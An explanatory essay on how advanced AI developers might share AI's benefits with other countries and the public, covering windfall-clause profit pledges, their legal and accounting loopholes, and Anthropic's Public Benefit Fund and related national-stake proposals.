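# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI while withholding the technical knowledge

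## What is shared and what is withheld

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI systems, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. If these systems bring the growth and scientific results their makers expect, much of the gain may go to the companies' owners and to richer countries. Benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to give part of the gains to people or countries that do not build advanced AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines international benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and wider social benefits.

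Under many proposals, AI developers would share money, use of their systems or computing power, but keep the technical knowledge another team would need to build or copy an advanced AI system. Some writers would consider this incomplete. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes technology transfer in the concept of benefit sharing, alongside the redistribution of economic gains and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly calls for controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications across borders, so that developing countries can catch up.

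### Weights, recipes and know-how

To make a model, a company runs a training program over an enormous collection of text, code and other data, on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, a little at a time until the model's outputs are good enough. The trained weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker. They can also adjust the weights further to change how the model behaves, which is called fine-tuning.

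The model file is the finished product, and nobody can tell from it which data the company chose or which settings it tried and dropped. That information is in the training methods and the code, and some of it is known only to the staff. This last part is called know-how, meaning practical knowledge of how to make something work that no patent or paper sets out. Dennis and colleagues note that developers rarely release everything an outsider would need to repeat a training run.

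Most people use these models through hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers. A user types into an app, or a programmer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and only the answer comes back. The provider sets the price and can refuse a request or close the account. With open weights, the developer instead posts the model file for anyone to download and run.

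People were using technologies they didn't know how to make long before computing. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) begins with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations. Only women attended by a Chamberlen benefited from the instrument until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented independently. Within a decade, forceps were standard practice in Europe. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every carmaker use its patent for the three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The Chamberlens never promised to share the benefits of their invention, so theirs is not a case of benefit-sharing, but it illustrates the harm secrecy can do when the holder serves only a few people.

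### Three things to share

Dennis and colleagues group the proposals by whether they share the resources that go into building AI, access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds. Some forms of resource-sharing and access-sharing also give the recipient knowledge, but sharing the proceeds never does.

| What the recipient gets | Group | Does technical knowledge pass on? | Can the giver take it back? |
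|---|---|---|---|
| Details of training methods and code | Resources | Yes, the recipe | No |
| Training for engineers | Resources | Yes, as far as the teachers have it | No |
| Datasets | Resources | An ingredient, without the recipe | Hardly |
| Chips | Resources | No | Hardly, once delivered |
| Metered computing time in the cloud | Resources | No | Yes |
| Open weights | Access | Yes, the finished model without the recipe | No |
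| An app or programming interface | Access | No | Yes |
| Cash or company shares | Proceeds | No | Future payments only |

The wording of a pledge seldom makes clear what will be shared. A company that promises "access" may mean use of a chatbot or a copy of the complete model, and a government that promises "resources" may mean the technical knowledge needed to build a model or an allowance of computing time.

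Money is the most flexible of these benefits, because recipients can spend it on things that have nothing to do with AI. A company can pay it out directly, for example under a windfall clause, an advance commitment to give away a set part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Governments can tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, or a public body can buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits some of its own shares to a fund for public purposes.

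No single item on the list is of much use alone. A published recipe is of little use to a team without chips, and the computing for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost an estimated $78 million. Chips are of little use without people who can run them, and those people often move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a count in which only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Even a free app needs a connection, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Withheld knowledge is one barrier among several, and the poorest recipients may meet others first.

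### What the sharing is for

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing: economic growth and development, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the leading states. A scheme that withholds technical knowledge serves these three motives very unequally.

Of the motives for sharing AI's benefits, economic growth depends least on sharing technical knowledge. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and a clinic or school gains from a working system whether or not anyone there could rebuild it. Price matters more, because in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Lower prices, subsidies or cash would all help, and none requires the provider to reveal technical knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give this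 motive a moral basis by arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they separate from any right to a say in how it is governed. Taken strictly, their principle allows a maker to keep its secrets as long as people receive the benefit, though they expect that AI will need a mix of methods, including open publication of research and release of models.

Self-determination is a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. A scheme that withholds technical knowledge serves it poorly. Money "may not address concerns around self-determination", as Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge in the short summary of the full report. Hosted access can even leave a country more exposed than before, if it rebuilds its public services around a foreign model and the provider then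 withdraws. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that the word "sharing" may itself hide dependency, since the countries of the Global Majority (roughly, those outside the rich West, where most people live) are asking for control over AI and for AI economies of their own. Computing power is the partial exception. It brings no knowledge from the giver, but local developers who train their own models on it will gain know-how.

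For governments that share out of strategic interest, keeping the knowledge is much of the point. They can offer benefits to win allies and markets, or make them conditional on safety standards, and they have more bargaining power if they can cut the benefits off. A state that expects a share of the gains also has less to fear from coming second in an AI race, so it may take fewer risks to win. Dennis and colleagues point to models of such races in which sharing the technology itself backfires, because it narrows the gap and draws the trailing state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money should narrow the gap less. But the giver's lasting control, which makes these schemes attractive to the leading states, is exactly what a country seeking self-determination wants to escape.

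### Why the makers keep the knowledge

One reason to withhold technical knowledge is the risk of misuse. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, and anyone who has the weights can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. A company that hosts its model can refuse dangerous requests and repair weaknesses when it finds them. The harms that people fear most are cyberattacks and biological weapons. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed to ban the export of AI techniques that generate and mutate malicious code, on the ground that non-state groups could use them against critical infrastructure (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026, in Chinese). OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early text model, but its chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls that worry misplaced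 in *Our principles*. GPT-2 could do very little by the standards of 2026, however, so its harmless release is weak evidence about current models. The misuse argument applies to a model that can write malware, but hardly to one that only reads chest X-rays.

For many companies, the details of training are the core of their intellectual property, and Dennis and colleagues observe that developers have become more guarded about their data as competition has increased. Firms may also limit what programmers can do through hosted access, because a rival could use the model's answers to train an imitation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that such limits can rule out socially valuable uses along with the copying. A company that gave away its best weights would probably have smaller profits to share, so a pledge to share profits depends to some extent on keeping the technical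 knowledge private.

Rivalry between states is another reason to withhold technical knowledge, and one that companies do not control. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing has begun to guard its own models. Its draft of 16 October 2026 would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, and it largely separates use from knowledge. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, websites and apps. According to the commerce ministry's answers in 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. AsiaOne places the draft within the competition with Washington, which could be true even though the ministry denies targeting any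 particular state. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licences for open-source exports, so it does not rule out open-weight releases.

### The promise in 2018 and in 2026

Since 2018, OpenAI has promised to spread the benefits of AI while expecting to publish less of its research. In 2016 and 2017 it described its goal in filings as spreading AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities" (Fortune, 2026). Its charter followed in 2018 (Clark, 2018). The first principle, "Broadly distributed benefits", commits OpenAI to using any influence over artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, for the benefit of all. The charter also says that OpenAI still publishes most of its research but expects that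 "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expects sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

By April 2026 OpenAI was promising people the use of AI. Altman wrote that the company wants truly general AI to reach as many people as possible, by which he meant easy-to-use systems with a lot of computing power behind them. He also wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, but never mentions having many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore supply everyone and still remain at the centre.

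Any arrangement of this kind, from a profit pledge to a free chatbot, has to answer four questions.

- What triggers it? Some promises take effect at once. Others wait for a threshold, which for a windfall clause could be as high as a tangible fraction of the whole world's economic output.
- What arrives? The recipient may get cash, a login or computer hours, and some of it might have come anyway. Leading chatbots were already available in most countries by early 2025, without any pledge. Additionality is the part of a benefit that would not have arrived without the promise.
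- Who can check? The profit figures, the usage records and the computing logs usually sit with the giver.
- Who can compel? A court can enforce a contract at home, but promises between countries often have no enforcer at all. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it.

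## Pledging a share of future profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full statement of the best-known proposal for sharing a company's future profits. A company that signs the clause is bound by contract to donate part of its annual profits if they ever pass a threshold, which is set as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The part it donates grows as its profits grow. The company signs the contract with a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the common good.

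The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea for a while but doubted that company directors could lawfully agree to it. O'Keefe studied that question as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that they could. In the 2020 report, O'Keefe and five co-authors were still "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the clause, and they presented their version as a draft for others to improve.

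### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against the world economy because a sum that looks enormous today could be ordinary in a much richer world. They define profits as income before tax and divide them into brackets, as many countries do with personal income. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. In the table, P is the company's profit for the year, W is gross world product and D is the donation it owes. The dollar figures assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its current size.

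| Profit as a share of W | In dollars | Rate on that slice | Total owed (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | 0.01 × (P − 0.001W) |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | 0.00009W + 0.20 × (P − 0.01W) |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | 0.01809W + 0.50 × (P − 0.1W) |

A company whose profits equal 2 per cent of gross world product, or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 per cent of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20 per cent of the last $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total of $250.8 billion is 0.209 per cent of gross world product and a little over a tenth of the company's profits.

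Below that level the clause requires very little. A company earning exactly 1 per cent of gross world product would owe less than 1 per cent of its profits, about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included these small early payments because a company that had already paid under the clause would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and because the distributor could set up its procedures while little money was at stake. They also wanted the total owed to rise smoothly so that a company would never gain by holding its profits down; even in the top bracket, it would keep half of every extra dollar.

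Under the schedule, the amount owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If one company earned 10 per cent of gross world product, it would owe about $2.17 trillion. If ten companies earned 1 per cent each, they would together owe $108 billion, a twentieth as much on the same total profit. This follows from the schedule's purpose, which was mainly to address the concentration of wealth in a very few firms. But a poor country would need a share of the gains just as much whether one company or ten earned them.

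### How far off the threshold is

Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, would currently owe nothing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so even with no costs Anthropic's profit would be below the lowest threshold of $120 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15 per cent. At that margin, it would need annual revenue of $800 billion to reach the lowest threshold and $8 trillion, about a fifteenth of gross world product, to reach the 20 per cent rate.

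The lower of those two figures is conceivable. It is about twelve times Anthropic's current revenue, which had itself grown about twelvefold in a year. But quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and no company can sustain twelvefold annual growth for long.

The chip maker Nvidia is already past the first threshold. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), it made a net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and about 93 per cent of its revenue came from its data centre business. At that rate it would make about $261 billion in a year. Under the clause, Nvidia would owe 1 per cent of the part above $120 billion, or roughly $1.4 billion (slightly more in practice, since the clause counts profits before tax). It returned about twenty times that amount, $28.1 billion, to its shareholders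 in that quarter alone. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they could name only one company with profits above 0.1 per cent of gross world product, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. The profits of Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, were about 0.06 per cent.

### Why a company might sign

The clause is voluntary, so O'Keefe and colleagues explain why a profit-seeking company would adopt it. They argue that it would earn goodwill among customers and the public. It would also help with staffing, because many AI researchers prefer to work for companies they consider responsible, and such companies can pay less. One study cited in the paper found wages 38 per cent lower at companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility than at those with a poor one. The company might also gain political protection. A government whose citizens stand to receive part of the windfall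 has less reason to seize the company's assets or tax it punitively, and other countries would object if the company's home state nationalised it.

The company weighs these benefits against a cost that looks small when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10 per cent a year, roughly the rate investors use for internet software companies, and arrive at a present cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

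That result depends almost entirely on the windfall being unlikely and far away. If the same company had a 10 per cent chance of a windfall in ten years, the same method would give a cost of about $170 billion, and it is not obvious that any amount of goodwill would be worth that. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise the problem and call the project time-sensitive, because a company becomes less likely to sign once it has a clear prospect of a windfall. Their remaining argument for such a company is that signing might cost it less than refusing. If a few firms grew that rich while many people lost their jobs, governments would come under great pressure to tax or expropriate them.

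A tax would achieve much of the same result, and a state could enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not offer the clause as a substitute for one. They argue for a contract largely because governments spend tax revenue mostly on their own citizens, and the companies most likely to earn a windfall are based in countries that are already rich. The clause could send the money anywhere. They suggest that a legitimate worldwide tax, if states ever agreed on one, should replace payments under the clause, but that a badly designed national tax should not.

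### What directors may lawfully promise

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to act in the best interests of the corporation. A shareholder could object that a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars breaks this duty. O'Keefe and colleagues think the objection would probably fail, partly because Delaware law expressly allows companies to make donations. Judges also defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, and they accept goodwill as a benefit even though nobody can measure it exactly.

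Delaware courts do require gifts to be reasonable in size. They use federal tax law as a guide, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the one Delaware case on the point, shareholders challenged a company's donations to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7 per cent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 per cent. The court approved a settlement that included the gift without deciding which side was right.

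Payments under the clause could exceed 10 per cent of profits, and do so slightly in the example of a company with profits of 2 per cent of gross world product. The authors argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, and they compare it with share options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year. Courts would ask only whether the award was sensible in 2005, even though it looks absurd in hindsight.

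The time limit on lawsuits also helps protect the pledge. A shareholder would normally have three years from the day the company signs to challenge it. Delaware judges have held that a company does not commit a new wrong each time it performs an old contract, so a shareholder who noticed the clause only when the first large payment fell due would probably be too late.

This reasoning depends on the windfall being improbable, so it is weaker for a leading AI company today than it was in 2020. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and its directors could hardly tell a court that they consider very large revenues a remote possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better ones.

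Anthropic's directors, however, could also defend a pledge as part of the company's purpose, without having to show that it pays for itself in goodwill. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of other people it affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The size of the gift could still matter, since the directors have to weigh the shareholders' interests too.

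For China, O'Keefe and colleagues offer only a preliminary view. Chinese company law calls for companies to bear social responsibilities. Courts cannot enforce that wording, but it gives some support to a pledge to share profits.

### How the profits could escape

A company that owes a share of its profits has a reason to report smaller ones. The simplest way is to spend the money on growth. Anthropic's operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, which it attributed mainly to buying expensive computing power on short contracts. Such spending may be sensible, but it still reduces the profit on which a donation would depend. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize the risk of needless spending but don't want the clause to leave a company with too little investment, and they leave the accounting rules that would separate the two for later work. One alternative they offer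 is basing the payment on the company's stock market value, which managers cannot lower without angering shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year without any profit.

Even honest accounts can give very different profit figures. For the same three months, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion and, on its adjusted measure, a profit. Nolan traces most of the net loss to an accounting charge that arose because the company's convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) had gained value. The operating loss includes $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, so that programme lowered the profit from which a pledged share would be paid. A clause that defined profit only as "income before tax" would leave room for long disputes.

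A company could try to avoid its pledge by moving profits to a sister company or subsidiary, as is common in tax planning. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. A company might also try to pay out its profits as dividends before the donation fell due. American law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's liabilities, which would include a binding pledge but not a statement of intent.

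Selling the business is harder to deal with. Suppose a company owns AI technology worth $3 trillion, of which $2 trillion would go to the distributor under some version of the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would gain nothing by selling the technology to a buyer that never signed, because the sale price is itself profit and the clause would take its share of that too. They would lose by accepting anything less than the full $3 trillion. This argument works if the technology is already worth trillions on the day of the sale, but it is weaker for an early sale, when the price might still be under the threshold. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the clause under English law, considers a developer that sells or exclusively licenses its technology just before the windfall. If the buyer acted in good faith, an English court would not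 order the developer to break that deal. The shareholders could also sell the company itself, in which case the price would go directly to them and would not be part of the company's profits.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any list of such safeguards would be long enough. In a critique written in 2020 and posted later as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike imagines a company with $11 trillion in annual profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. The clause's drafters must do their work beforehand, perhaps with a budget of $10 million, so they would face an opponent with a million times their resources. The most lopsided case Leike could find was McDonald's libel suit against two campaigners who had spent about £30,000, where the ratio was below a thousand to one.

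Leike admits that the numbers are invented, and under the 2020 schedule a company would gain less by escaping the clause. On $11 trillion of profits it would owe just under $2 trillion, the most it could sensibly spend to escape, though that is still about 200,000 times the drafters' budget. A reader of the post objected that lawyers' fees have diminishing returns, since after some point the evidence and the judge matter more than another billion dollars. This is probably true in a courtroom, but a company looking for a loophole would also have years to reorganise its business around the wording. Unlike a tax law, which a legislature can amend whenever companies find a way round it, a contract changes only if both sides agree. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that some ways round the clause probably remain. It is also unclear whether anyone could make a company pay once it refused.

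The money may also never reach a company that signed. Competition can pass the gains on to customers, as it partly did when Anthropic's price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Cheaper AI is itself a benefit, but it goes to people who already use AI. The gains can also go to suppliers. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, and a clause signed only by AI developers would not cover any of that money. O'Keefe and colleagues offer no specific remedy for either case. Their proposal is for a world in which one company or a few take most of the profits, and they expect other policies to deal with other outcomes.

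Another problem is that investors may prefer a rival that has not signed, because it can hand over all its profits. If the signatory then falls behind, the windfall goes to a company that never pledged to share it. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid such effects. They suggest that the company could pay the distributor in shares instead of cash and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This protects the new investors, but the public gets paid only after them.

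Profits may never reach the threshold, in which case the clause will pay out little or nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this as a feature of a promise designed for an extreme case. They add that a pledge could still do some good without distributing any money, because people who know they would share in a windfall may worry less about AI, and other companies may come to see sharing as normal. A lower threshold would make payment more likely, but it would also raise the expected cost of signing, and the low expected cost made signing attractive and lawful.

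### Who would receive the money

The 2020 report sketches three possible distributors. In the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the most effective projects they could find, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly helped their own country. The AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. These teams could buy computing power or access to existing AI systems, and the company could meet part of its obligation by supplying these services itself, but only if a team asked for them. In the Windfall Trust, every living person (or perhaps every adult) would be an equal beneficiary.

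Equal shares would be small at first. If the $250.8 billion from a company with profits equal to 2 per cent of gross world product went to everyone alive, each person would receive about $30 a year. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $360, or roughly a dollar a day. The paper questions whether cash should be the whole plan, citing the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar.

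None of the sketches gives the recipients a say over the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find private control of such powerful systems unacceptable however widely the profits are shared, and they deliberately leave that question open. They would also make any shares that a company paid out non-voting, partly to avoid legal trouble.

The Windfall Trust has since become its own project. The Future of Life Institute describes a fund that belongs to all of humanity, in which everyone would hold a share from birth, with the windfall clause as one possible source of funding. In a talk published by the Foresight Institute as *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova presents a version that would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, rather than equal payments to everyone, and raise that income as the fund grew. The project was still working on the legal questions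 and on how to govern the fund.

To strengthen the contract, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* recommends that the company promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because an English court is more likely to order delivery of something the distributor cannot buy elsewhere. The paper was to be part of a series on seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

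## Giving the public shares in AI companies

A windfall clause pays nothing until a company is enormously profitable, but shares have a price as soon as investors expect profits. Anthropic would owe nothing under the clause at present, yet the 5 per cent of its shares that it had set aside for public purposes were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, their third day of trading, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

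A holder of 5 per cent of a company has a claim on 5 per cent of its profits, whatever their size. Payments under the windfall clause reach 5 per cent of profits only when a company earns about 1.3 per cent of gross world product, or some $1.5 trillion a year. The shares are more generous below that level, and the clause is more generous above it because its rates keep rising.

Giving the public shares also avoids some disputes over how to measure profit. A public fund that holds shares has the same interest as the other investors, who will object for their own sake if managers move profits to a sister company.

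A share produces cash only when the company pays a dividend or the holder sells. Anthropic is unlikely to pay dividends soon. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), about $70.7 billion of the company's spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. A public holder that never sells could therefore own valuable shares for years without receiving any money from them to distribute.

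The holder's fraction of the company also shrinks whenever the company issues new shares, which investors call dilution. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares when it joined the stock market in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and two days later it announced the sale of another 147 million to the banks that ran the offering (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, or about 313 million shares if they paid the public price of $83. These sales cut a 5 per cent stake, measured on the June share count, to 4.6 per cent at most. The public holder lost little money, because Anthropic received cash for the new shares. Shares that a company gives away, for example to staff, do reduce the value of everyone else's.

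### The terms of Anthropic's fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new body, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, "subject to stockholder approval". 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026) (in Japanese) reports that the final prospectus, filed on 19 November, describes the transfer as complete, so the stockholders presumably approved it. The fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price. This was 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares on 30 June, counting all the options and convertible notes that could become shares.

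The fund holds Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares otherwise carry the same rights as the ordinary shares on the stock market, apart from a rule on conversion. The fund therefore has a claim on Anthropic's profits but no say over its models. It also receives no technical knowledge, and its shares are worth more if Anthropic's rivals never get that knowledge either.

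The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it holds shares in Anthropic. No value leaves the group until the fund passes on the shares or the money from selling them. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. American tax law requires a private foundation, the usual form for a charity with one large donor, to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets a year, or about $3.7 billion for a foundation with $74 billion. A limited liability company has no such duty, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for payments.

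Anthropic has not named any recipients. It says the fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations", and could address problems such as AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with that effect, and says bolder approaches may be needed. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has not said whether the fund would pay affected workers directly. The only firm restriction is that Anthropic will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

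The fund is separate from Anthropic's other public-benefit work, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, which the company keeps in-house because it also has commercial value. In principle, this separation makes it easier to judge whether the fund provides benefits that would not have happened anyway. Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to offer discounts without any pledge, but much less reason to give away $70 billion in shares.

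### How the stake could grow

Anthropic said in October that the board could add another 2 per cent of the company "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". This wording can be read in two ways that give very different results.

Suppose the baseline is the offer price of $83 and the shares triple to a little over $249. If each 50 per cent increase is measured from the last threshold, the first three thresholds are $124.50, $186.75 and $280.13. The shares have passed two, so the board could add 4 points and raise the fund's stake to 9 per cent. If every increase is instead half of the original $83, the first four thresholds are $124.50, $166, $207.50 and $249. The shares have passed all four, so the board could add 8 points and raise the stake to 13 per cent. For a company worth about $4.5 trillion, the 4-point difference is worth $180 billion.

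The gap widens as the company grows. The table shows the largest stake the fund could reach under each reading, ignoring dilution, when the share price is just above the multiple in the first column.

| Share price, compared with $83 | Each 50% counted from the last threshold | Each 50% counted from $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times ($124.50) | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times ($166) | 7% | 9% |
| 3 times ($249) | 9% | 13% |
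| 5 times ($415) | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times ($830) | 15% | 41% |

The final prospectus confirms the smaller numbers. 日本時事新聞 reports that the first threshold is 50 per cent above the offer price of $83, and each later one is 50 per cent above the one before. The fund could hold a fifth of the company only after the shares passed eight thresholds, when they would be worth more than 25 times the offer price and the company about $38 trillion.

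The prospectus also measures growth by the share price, whereas the October announcement referred to the company's value. This matters because a company can increase its total value by selling new shares and keeping the cash, and that growth does not count towards the thresholds. A brief surge in the price does not count either, because the shares must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. Their average closing price over the ten trading days before the contribution must also be above it. From their closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the shares would have to rise by 42 per cent to reach the first threshold. The 90-day test rules out any addition before spring 2027.

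Passing a threshold allows the board to contribute shares but does not require it to. The directors decide each time, and they may contribute less than 2 per cent. Anthropic compares the scheme to executive pay in technology companies, where executives often receive more shares as the company's value rises, except that here the extra shares go to the public benefit. The comparison leaves out that executives, unlike the fund, are usually entitled by contract to the shares once they meet the target.

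At the first threshold, 2 per cent of the company would be worth about $46 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the cost once the fund gave the shares away. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of such commitments comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The board will face such a test when it first decides on an extra 2 per cent.

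### Who decides when the shares leave

For now, the board decides what the fund pays out. Once the board has approved separate rules for the fund, the fund's managers will decide. The first four managers, none of whom represents the people who might receive the money, are Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei, its co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that elects most of the company's directors.

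The fund holds about three-quarters as many shares as Anthropic sold in its stock market offering, the largest in history, so selling them quickly would push the price down. The prospectus warns investors of the same effect if charities sell the shares the founders have promised to donate. Three of the fund's four managers are co-founders with large shareholdings of their own, which gives them a personal reason to sell slowly.

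Waiting can also be sensible for a fund that expects the company to grow, since it would have more to give later. But its stake could lose just as much value. The stake was worth $94 billion at the opening price of $111.50 on 19 November, and $20 billion less two trading days later.

Anthropic says that about a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes, including shares pledged by its founders and staff. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give. About half the employees have pledged shares, and the company contributes up to three shares for each one they pledge. Canelakes's recalculation of TechCrunch's estimates puts the fund, the employees' pledges and the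 company's match at about $136 billion at the offer price. Adding the founders' pledges brings the total to nearer a sixth of the company than a fifth.

The employees' shares may not reach charities quickly either. Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have put theirs into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants over time. The law does not require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year.

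### Three plans for a national stake

Three other plans would give a country a stake, and each would give the public a stronger claim than Anthropic's fund does. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund for the United States. A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets and pays the returns to citizens or spends them on public purposes. OpenAI wanted every citizen to have a stake in the growth from AI, including people who own no investments. The fund could hold shares in companies that use AI as well as in those that build it. OpenAI left the government and the AI companies to work out how to finance it.

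Press reports have also described an offer of a 1 to 5 per cent stake to the US government. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would give the public a 50 per cent stake.

| Plan | Who gives | Who holds the shares | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, by choice | A company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic has not said |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | A public fund | Citizens of the United States |
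| Reported offer of 1 to 5 per cent | A company, by choice | The US government | The Treasury, unless Congress decides otherwise |
| Sanders bill | Companies, by law | The American public | The American public |

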